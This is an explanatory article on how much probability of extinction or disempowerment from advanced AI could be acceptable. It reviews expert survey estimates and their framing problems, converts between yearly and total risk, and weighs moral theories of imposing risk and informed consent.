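# How much risk of extinction or disempowerment from advanced AI is acceptable, and who should bear it

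## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than today's will kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Several of the people who build such systems consider the danger real and continue to build them. This raises a different question of how high a probability of disaster could be acceptable, and who should bear it, when the danger falls on people who had no part in the decision.

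People in the field use p(doom), short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. This estimate does not determine how high that probability can be before AI development should stop. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe human disempowerment, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Asked what pace of worldwide development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So some of the researchers who put the risk at 10% or more almost certainly chose the current pace or a faster one.

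Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory. Outsiders hear the figure differently, because almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

### Outcomes and attitudes

Extinction means the death of every human being. Disempowerment means a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. It can happen without a revolt by machines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and other social systems until they can't regain it.

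Many warnings cover both extinction and disempowerment. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (making an AI system's aims match those of people) and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". That would be disempowerment, but possibly not extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of such a loss in the very near term, without a numerical estimate.

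Three further terms concern how much risk someone takes or ought to take. Risk appetite is how much risk an actor is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. For example, a company might be willing to train a system that carries a 1% chance of disaster because it hopes for new medicines and large profits. Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk an actor will put up with or commits not to exceed. If the company promises to halt if its own estimate ever passes 2%, its risk tolerance is 2%. Both are facts about the company that an observer could learn from its conduct and documents. Acceptable risk is the level that it would be right to accept. A critic who argues that no private firm may expose the world to more than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is making a claim about acceptable risk, and the company cannot answer it by pointing out how much risk it is willing to run.

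### Published estimates

The most widely cited estimates of this risk come from the AI Impacts surveys. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked each participant one of three similar questions. The general version, which set no time limit, asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The second version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording, and the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

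On the general question, the mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed those answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Reporting the median, 5%, as the view of AI researchers therefore hides wide disagreement among them.

In the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median on the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, as Portfolio reports. The surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses and about a tenth replied, which left 1,580 respondents after they removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample came. The answers also don't reflect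 AI developments since 2024.

Individual estimates differ in which event they cover and whether they are conditional. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and Axios report the figure without conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and tied the 10% to a lack of proper safeguards, which would make it a conditional forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That covers more than extinction, so someone could accept Amodei's 25% and still put the chance of extinction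 much lower.

Other insiders give higher or lower estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in interviews covered by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. At the extremes, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

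In Field's own survey of 111 AI experts, answers clustered around two views of AI, which may explain this spread. One view treats AI as a tool that people can switch off, and the other as an agent that may come to resist them. Respondents who saw AI as a tool worried less and knew less of the safety literature. The sample is small, though, and most of its few safety researchers came through a single fellowship, so the link between knowledge and worry may partly reflect who goes into safety work. Optimists argue, as the Los Angeles Times summarises it, that people and governments have usually fixed such problems as they emerged, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world.

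### The dispute over the numbers

Some researchers doubt that these figures measure anything. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of the questions presupposed the outlook of people already worried about extinction, and because he did not think most respondents performed a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions do not specify how humanity would die out. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

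The 2023 results support part of the complaint about framing. Researchers gave a median probability of 10% to disaster from human inability to control advanced AI, but 5% to disaster from AI advances in general, as they had in 2022. The first is a subset of the second, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but comparable groups who understood the question well should have given the broader event an equal or higher probability. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question, and were much lower when it included example odds of rare events.

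Estimates also depend on who is asked. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a Harvard talk by Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the general question from 2023 but told respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70% in roughly an hour. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else's views, but it does show that estimates can change substantially in one evening.

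Agreement between sources also doesn't always confirm an estimate. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models probably repeat their training data, including published expert polls.

Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. They respond that educated guesses are all anyone has, that these guesses come from people who know the technology, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. The last argument is weaker here because critics allege that the wording or the sample biased the guesses in one direction, and averaging only cancels errors that fall on both sides of the truth.

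A stronger reply, which does not depend on the surveys, is that a decision made without a number still implies one. Let *B* be the benefit if a project succeeds and *L* the loss if it ends in disaster, both measured against not going ahead, and let *p* be the probability of disaster. For someone who weighs outcomes by their probability, going ahead is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently, if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). This threshold is the break-even risk, at which going ahead is exactly as good as not going ahead. A director who believes the loss would be 99 times the benefit and builds anyway, while refusing to name a probability, is acting as though *p* were below 1%.

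This argument sets a ceiling on *p* but doesn't show that 5% or 10% is accurate. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks it is wrong to expose others to such a danger at any odds. Dietterich could accept the whole argument and still reasonably want research into each risk instead of a poll. But the argument does rule out treating the lack of a good estimate as permission to proceed.

### Periods and units

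An estimate of risk must also state the period it covers. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, humanity gets through *n* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *P* is the risk over the whole period, then 1 − *P* = (1 − *r*)^*n*, so *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). For a 10% risk over ten years, *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Someone who mistook the 10% for a yearly figure would calculate a 65% risk over the decade.

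The table applies this formula to several estimates. Two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, under slow and under rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Constant yearly risk |
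|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.05% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress (median) | Over 10% of people die | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Expert panel, slow progress (median) | Over 10% of people die | To 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% | Impossible to calculate |

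Hubinger's figure is twice the researchers', but it covers a much shorter period, so the risk per year is about twenty times as high. It is also for a narrower event. The period can also change when a figure is reported. The Los Angeles Times article gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary at its head refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade", which leaves little more than four years and more than doubles the yearly risk.

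The constant yearly rate is a simplifying assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or roughly 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% a year from then until 2100. A cap on the total risk for all time can hold only if the yearly risk falls towards zero. At a steady 1.05% a year, the total reaches 65% over a century and keeps climbing towards certainty.

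A limit on the risk from each system raises a similar problem. If twenty new systems each carry an independent 1% risk, their combined risk is about 18%. If the risk instead comes from one flaw they all share, the first system may account for nearly all of the combined risk.

### Four parties

A risk can be acceptable to some people and not to others, so the question concerns four groups: those who decide whether to build and release a system, those who gain from it, those who are exposed to the danger, and those who could pay for harm or for protection against it. One person can fill all four roles, as when a climber chooses a route, but with advanced AI the roles are split among different people. A company's leaders decide, within whatever limits governments set. Investors and employees gain early, and patients and consumers may gain later. Everyone alive is exposed, including people who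 will never use the product.

Risk imposition is exposing other people to a chance of harm through one's own actions. A third party is someone exposed to a risk who did not choose the activity that creates it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, found a similar division for AI risks in general. The experts judged users and affected stakeholders most vulnerable to the risks, and general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing them.

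The role of paying is the hardest to fill. Axios reported in September 2026 that a stock-market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Divided among about eight billion people, that would be about $250 each, if the company's shares kept their value through the disaster that made payment necessary. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so any payment for that risk would have to come beforehand.

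Different kinds of evidence on these matters can establish different things. Moral argument bears on what people may do to one another. Calculations and economic models can show what follows from stated values and assumptions, while studies of behaviour and opinion can show what people put up with. Safety rules, company documents and laws can show what institutions have allowed or promised, rightly or wrongly.

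## Moral arguments about exposing other people to risk

The legal scholar Barbara Fried, quoted in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), argues that no act is certain beforehand to harm anyone. Even someone who points a gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger may do no harm, because the gun could misfire or be empty. A moral theory that covered only acts with known results would therefore cover almost no real conduct, so a theory must also explain when one person may expose others to a chance of harm. Philosophers have based their explanations on the total expected benefit of the act, the rights of the people it endangers, the fairness of a system in which people impose risks on one another, and whether the person acting could justify the act to each person separately.

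### Expected benefit

On the simplest view, imposing a risk is permissible whenever its expected benefit is higher than that of holding back. The expected benefit is the sum of the possible benefits and harms to everyone, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company's new AI system has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and would otherwise save 100 million lives. The expected loss is 80 million lives and the expected gain is 99 million, so on this view the company should release the system. The break-even risk is about 1.2%, so at a 2% chance the company should not release it.

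Some analysts define "risk" by this calculation. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) lists among the word's common technical meanings the statistical expectation value of unwanted events, which is roughly their probability multiplied by their severity.

The view counts every life equally, and it explains why an ambulance may drive fast through a town. But it adds all gains and losses into one total, so it makes no difference who gains and who faces the danger, even if a company's owners take nearly all of the benefit while strangers bear nearly all of the risk. In a conference talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson argued that weighing total risks against total benefits leaves out people's rights, their consent, the fairness of the distribution and the agent's intentions.

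### Rights and compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats individual rights as boundaries that others may not cross without permission. An assault plainly crosses one, but Nozick found it much harder to say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same injury does too. One approach is to set a limit on expected harm and treat any act above it as a violation. Natural-rights thinkers usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a limit higher than that would permit petty theft. A limit as low as the loss of a penny would forbid many activities that carry some chance of death. Nozick concluded that it is difficult to imagine a principled place to draw the line.

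He then compared three policies: banning a risky act, allowing it if the agent pays the people it harms, and allowing it if the agent pays everyone it endangers.

Paying only the victims is the easiest form of compensation to run, but it leaves people afraid. Nozick imagined a stranger who announces that he may break someone's arm in the next month and will pay $2,000 if he does. The money might cover the injury in full, but the person would still spend the month afraid. People who were frightened but never attacked would get nothing. Nozick thought this justified prohibiting acts that spread general fear, even when the agent could pay for every injury. By this argument, widespread dread of AI would harm the public even if the disaster never came.

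Death is a harder case because money may not be able to make up for it. Nozick suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to any compensation owed to their estates if a risk killed them. A firm could buy many of these rights and collect on the few deaths that occurred. This could work for traffic accidents, but nobody would buy the right to compensation for deaths in an extinction, so a developer who followed his scheme would have to pay everyone in advance or stop. Anthropic's possible $2 trillion valuation, divided among everyone alive, would give each person about $250. As payment for a 1% risk of death, that values a life at $25,000.

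Nozick also considered what society owes to people it bars from taking risks. Someone with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a driving ban would seriously disadvantage him in a society built around cars, so there is a case for making those who gain safety compensate him. Residents near a factory, however, owe its owner nothing for blocking an efficient but very risky process. Training advanced AI looks more like the factory case, since people don't need to do it to live a normal life.

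Judith Jarvis Thomson treated rights as claims that other considerations can outweigh. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) illustrates her position with someone who suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to survive, when the drug belongs to a person away on holiday. Taking it is permissible but still infringes the owner's right, so the taker owes compensation afterwards. The greater the burden on the owner, the more good the infringement must do to be permissible.

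Thomson nevertheless denied that people have a general right not to be put at risk. In an essay in *Rights, restitution, and risk* (1986), she describes accidentally killing a neighbour by turning on her stove. She holds that turning on the stove was permissible, even though she ought not to have caused the death. Some philosophers doubt that both judgements can be true.

In the case of AI, the dispute is over whether to judge a developer by the facts or by the evidence. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek criticises Thomson for relying on facts that emerge only afterwards. Oberdiek would judge people by the evidence, including what a reasonably careful investigation would have found. On his view, a company that releases a dangerous system without testing it does wrong even if no harm results, and it can't plead ignorance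 of what the tests would have shown.

Many people intuitively think that imposing a risk can be wrong even when no harm follows. Suppose one person plays Russian roulette on another and the chamber is empty. Smith observes that in cases like this, the potential victim or a bystander could have used force to prevent the act, and punishment would be legitimate afterwards. This suggests that the potential victim had a right against the risk as well as the injury.

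### The paralysis problem

Driving to work, lighting a stove and flying a plane all carry a small chance of killing someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. If it is always wrong to expose people to such risks, almost nothing is permissible. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways of keeping the right without this result. The first is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, but this faces the same difficulty Nozick had in finding one. The second is to give up the idea that rights are absolute and require compensation whenever someone infringes them.

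McCarthy defends a right against all impositions of risk, and he uses Thomson's own account of rights to explain why driving is still permissible. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm burdens someone as much as a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm. A small burden needs only a small good to justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation would normally be wrong whatever good came of it.

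A pair of cases challenges this account. A man who takes a Sunday drive for pleasure exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Many people would think it wrong for him to get the same pleasure by playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers, although the risk to Jones is the same. McCarthy replies that intentions can count too, since an intended bad outcome is harder to justify than one that is merely foreseen. AI developers are like the driver in this respect, because they don't intend extinction.

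They impose a much larger risk than he does. A 10% chance of extinction exposes Jones to 100,000 times the danger of the Sunday drive. The paralysis problem is a reason to reject a rule that forbids even trivial risks, but it doesn't support imposing large ones.

Small risks can also add up. Nozick pointed out that an act may be too unlikely to hurt anyone to be alarming, while many such acts together are alarming. Banning all of them would be stricter than necessary, but deciding which ones to allow seems to require a central authority. The same difficulty would arise if a dozen AI companies each ran a risk that looked tolerable on its own.

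Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) that the paralysis problem defeats any theory that refuses to add up benefits across people. In her view, freedom of action always conflicts with freedom from expected harm, and societies can regulate ordinary risks only if small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one. McCarthy's account partly allows this, because the good that justifies infringing a right may be spread over many people. He leaves open whether at least one person must also gain more than the holder of the right loses.

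### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson answers the paralysis problem by judging risks as parts of a system. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. It is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, because pedestrians face danger from other people's cars and in return get ambulances, deliveries and the freedom to drive. Large gains for other people are not enough to override the right, as they could be on the expected-benefit view.

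The legal philosopher Charles Fried had a similar idea. As Nozick reports it, people would agree to a pool of "normal" risks of death, in which each person gains the right to endanger others in pursuit of his own aims and gives them the same right. Nozick objected that a child who dies from someone else's risk-taking has not benefited comparably from the pool.

Applying Hansson's criterion to AI requires identifying the system of risk-taking to which the danger belongs. Drivers endanger one another to similar degrees, whereas a small number of people at AI companies may endanger billions who impose no comparable risk on them. A defender could describe the system more broadly, as a technological society in which everyone benefits from other people's power stations, medicines and aircraft and lives with the dangers. The verdict then depends heavily on how broadly one defines the system, because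 almost any single danger looks acceptable when grouped with all of modern technology. This grouping is also less plausible for extinction because, unlike a plane crash, it would leave no survivors to continue exchanging risks and benefits.

The system must also work to the advantage of each person it exposes to risk. Growth in the world's total income would not be enough if a subsistence farmer gained little from it but faced the same risk of death as everyone else. Fast AI development might be worth the risk for an elderly patient waiting for a cure but not for a healthy child facing the same risk. The result also depends on the alternative. If slower development offered most of the same benefits with a fraction of the danger, comparing fast development only with having no AI would be misleading. The developer would have to show the farmer and the child that they gain from the extra speed.

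The remaining condition is equity. Everyone would be equally exposed to extinction, but the exchange would still be unfair if the benefits went mainly to investors, employees and paying customers. Taxes or public shareholdings could spread the gains. Hansson also rejects the idea that experts alone should decide about risks, which suggests that people need some influence over the decision as well as a share of the gains.

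Currently, a project with a substantial chance of causing extinction would have difficulty meeting the conditions of exchange and equity. It is less clear whether such a project works to each person's advantage, because that depends on disputed estimates of the danger and the benefits.

### Justification to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, the view that an act is right only if the agent can justify it to everyone. In Rüger's summary, the act must follow a principle that no single person could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. Many weak complaints cannot together outweigh one strong one, so someone who could either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of strangers a mild headache should save Ann.

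Contractualism compares individuals' losses without adding them together, which can lead to implausible conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Derek Parfit in which a woman, Blue, and as many as a million others will die at 30. One policy would let Blue live to 70 and do nothing for the others, and another would let everyone live to 35. Blue stands to lose far more than any other single person, so contractualism seems to favour the first policy, a result Parfit thought clearly wrong. Bognar argues in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* that contractualism is the wrong basis for public decisions about lockdowns and quarantines.

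When results are uncertain, contractualists must also decide when to measure complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and discount a possible harm by its improbability. Ex post contractualists look at how people actually fare and, as Zameska explains, count the full value of an outcome, however unlikely it was.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante form with a case that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so about a thousand children will die.

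The vaccine that paralyses is better ex post, because some child will almost certainly die under the risky one, and no child with a paralysed leg has as strong a complaint as a child who dies. But the risky vaccine is better ex ante. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then the vaccine that paralyses is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared about only one child would choose the risky vaccine, whichever child that was. Whatever happened, officials could therefore tell each child that they had acted in that child's best interest.

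Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work. One reason to abandon the view is that it brings back the paralysis problem. In a large country somebody will certainly die on the roads, and that person's complaint is stronger than that of anyone who merely had to give up driving. Ex ante contractualists can permit driving because each person's gain from it may outweigh their own small risk.

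Rüger objects that the ex ante approach gives ignorance too much weight. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one box whose glass can't stop a bullet, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries and a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 when the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism then favours shooting at the weak box, even though the only difference is that nobody knows who is in it.

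*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses Michael Otsuka's version of the problem, which is closer to public policy. Officials must let a hazard escape either over Florida, where one known resident will lose a leg, or over California, where each of forty million people will face a small risk of death. If that risk is small enough, ex ante reasoning supports choosing California even when someone there is sure to die.

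*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why people deserve compensation when a useful but risky practice harms them. If the practice was justifiable to them beforehand, they seem to have no complaint when it harms them. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that ex ante contractualism may not provide a complete ethics of risk, but that it identifies considerations any such ethics needs.

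Extinction avoids the problem of the unknown victim, because everyone would be a victim, but it raises a different problem for the ex ante view. Suppose that faster AI development gives every healthy person a 1% risk of death and gives one terminally ill patient a 5% chance of a cure, with the same number of years at stake for each. The patient's complaint against delay is then stronger than any other individual's complaint. Since the ex ante view doesn't add complaints together across people, it implies that development should go faster for the patient's sake, despite the risk to eight billion people and 80 million expected deaths. This is hard to believe, and it supports Barbara Fried's claim that the number of people affected has to count somewhere.

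Contractualists also ask whether people could have protected themselves. In an example of Scanlon's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a city has to remove hazardous waste, and the work will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone who comes near. The officials may go ahead, because leaving the waste in place is more dangerous and residents who heed the warnings can stay indoors. Neither reason clearly applies to AI. A developer would have to show that holding back was more dangerous, and nobody could avoid extinction by heeding a warning.

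### A million separate risks and one shared risk

Road deaths and vaccine deaths happen to some people while others live, but extinction would kill everyone at once. To see whether this difference matters, we can compare two equally beneficial vaccines, each given to a million children. The separate-risk vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from it. The shared-risk vaccine gives each child the same chance, but either all of them die or none do.

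The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 for both vaccines. The separate-risk vaccine has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, chance of killing at least one child, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of killing nine or more. The shared-risk vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million children, and otherwise it kills none.

| Way of judging | What it compares | Does it separate the two vaccines? |
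|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit, counting deaths | One expected death in each case | No |
| Right against risk (McCarthy) | The same burden on each child | No |
| Fair exchange (Hansson) | The same risk and advantage for each child | No |
| Ex ante contractualism (Frick) | The same complaint from each child | No |
| Ex post contractualism, by the likely outcome | A death is likely only with separate risks | Yes, in favour of the shared risk |
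| Ex post contractualism, by any possible outcome | A child might die in each case, and complaints don't add up | No, unless numbers break ties |
| Payment to victims (Nozick) | The payer might cover a few deaths but not a million | Yes, in favour of separate risks |

Most of these theories treat the two vaccines alike because they start from each child's position, which is the same with either vaccine. The expected-benefit view treats them alike because it counts a million deaths as exactly a million times as bad as one.

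Ex post contractualists who judge by the likely outcome should prefer the shared-risk vaccine, since it will almost certainly leave no child with a complaint. People who care about equality in how lives turn out have a similar reason to prefer it, because no child dies while the others live. But judging by the likely outcome would also permit a 10% chance of extinction, since probably nobody would die. Counting every possible death at full weight avoids that conclusion but would again forbid driving.

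A tie-breaking rule might help contractualists account for the number of people at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist argument for rescuing five swimmers from one rock instead of a lone swimmer from another. The lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the claims of the other four break the tie. Similar reasoning would make a million deaths worse than one, but it doesn't settle how to compare a very small chance of losing a million children with the likely loss of one or two.

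If the shared disaster is worse, it is probably because of harms beyond each child's own loss. A city that loses one child keeps its schools and can support the bereaved family, but losing all of its children would also take away much of its future. Someone who accepts this can still hold the expected-benefit view and count a million simultaneous deaths as more than a million times as bad as one. How far this reasoning extends to human extinction depends on whether the lives of people not yet born count.

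A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion people has the same expected toll as 8,000 separate deaths, but it could leave nobody alive to correct the mistake. So showing that AI exposes each person to no more danger than driving does isn't enough to make the risk acceptable.

### Why the arguments give no number

Moral arguments alone don't determine how high a risk of extinction could be acceptable. Nozick found no principled threshold. McCarthy requires the good to outweigh the burden "sufficiently" but doesn't specify how much is sufficient. Applying Hansson's criterion requires estimating how each person would fare with and without AI development, and ex ante contractualists need values for different lives, like the 8 and the 10 in the vaccine case. The expected-benefit view gives an exact figure, but only once someone has estimated the benefits. If the AI system in the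 earlier example saved a billion lives instead of 100 million, the break-even risk would rise from 1.2% to about 11%.

These arguments mainly help settle to whom a developer owes a justification. On the rights views, someone who imposes a risk is accountable for the burden on each person endangered, even when a greater good outweighs it. Hansson and the contractualists go further and require reasons that hold from that person's own point of view. A developer does not give such a reason by citing only the total benefit or by pointing out that he runs the same risk himself.

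## Consent by volunteers and its limits

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift for a ship. He asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Sensible passengers would refuse, but if they all agreed, the driver would not wrong them by trying, however foolish the attempt. If the taxi fell onto the ship, though, the passengers' agreement would not justify his actions to the crew.

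*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains that a competent adult who consents to an act permits what would otherwise violate her rights. Her consent waives her own claim but no one else's. The legal maxim for this is *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that a willing person is not wronged. The maxim applies only to people who were really willing, so it matters what counts as real willingness.

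### What makes consent valid

The fullest account of consent comes from the ethics of research on human subjects, which developed in response to abuses. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and researchers in the Tuskegee study withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis long after it became generally available. In 1979 a US national commission set out principles for such research in the *Belmont Report*. Under these principles, a volunteer must receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily.

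The information given to volunteers includes the risks, the expected benefits and the freedom to withdraw at any time. The commission suggested that volunteers may want to know more than patients do, because they take on a danger that their own care doesn't require. Researchers must check that volunteers have understood, and must check more carefully when the risk is more serious. Agreement isn't voluntary if it comes from a threat or undue influence, which can include an excessive reward.

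A volunteer must also be competent to make the decision and have a real chance to refuse. People disagree about what counts as a real chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some people think his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But that would mean a rich patient couldn't consent to an unpleasant drug that was her only hope, which seems wrong. One solution is to treat consent as defective only when the offer itself unfairly takes away a person's other options, as a robber's demand for money or a life does.

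Consent can be valid even when the risks are uncertain. Volunteers can agree to take a drug whose side effects scientists don't yet know, although hiding a known danger from them would be a serious breach. So a person could validly agree to a risk from AI that nobody can measure, if the developer admitted the uncertainty and disclosed its own estimates.

### A mountaineer, a test pilot and an AI company

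In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible but not certain, people should warn him and then let him cross, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too delirious or agitated to think clearly.

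A mountaineer who knows the route, has heard the warnings and could have stayed at home can consent to the risk of climbing a remote peak. Her family may suffer if she dies, but the decision is hers. If her route runs above a road and she starts knocking rocks onto it, her consent is no longer enough, because the drivers below have not agreed to the risk.

Suppose a test pilot flies an unproven aircraft over a city. His consent may be even better informed than the mountaineer's, since he understands the machine. His presence in the cockpit may also reassure people that he thinks it will stay in the air. But neither means that the people below have consented. He could fly over a desert instead, and if he couldn't, he would need some other justification for endangering them.

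Medical researchers face the pilot's problem when they deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease, because the volunteers could infect others. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports that some ethicists argue researchers should seek consent from the people or communities at risk. Researchers can avoid needing this consent by reducing the risk to outsiders to near zero, for example by keeping volunteers in strict isolation while they are contagious. Such isolation places a considerable burden on the people who chose to take part.

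In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), the bioethicist Robert Steel notes that US regulations set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on bystanders and don't require their consent. A commissioned report on proposed Zika studies was stricter and accepted only near-zero risks to bystanders.

The staff of an AI company meet some of the conditions of consent better than most volunteers. They understand the technology, and many could find other well-paid work. But their information about the risk may still be poor. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. An astronaut who relied on the managers' figure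 would have consented to a risk about 1,000 times smaller than the engineers' estimate.

Large rewards might also distort the judgement of employees who own shares. Philosophers who study undue influence tend to think that rewards do this less often than ethics committees fear, so it is fair to assume that most AI employees validly consent to the risk to themselves.

AI researchers who consent to this risk can't later withdraw from it the way a drug trial volunteer can by stopping the drug. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", Axios reported. After resigning, he no longer contributed to the danger but was still exposed to it, as a third party like almost everyone else.

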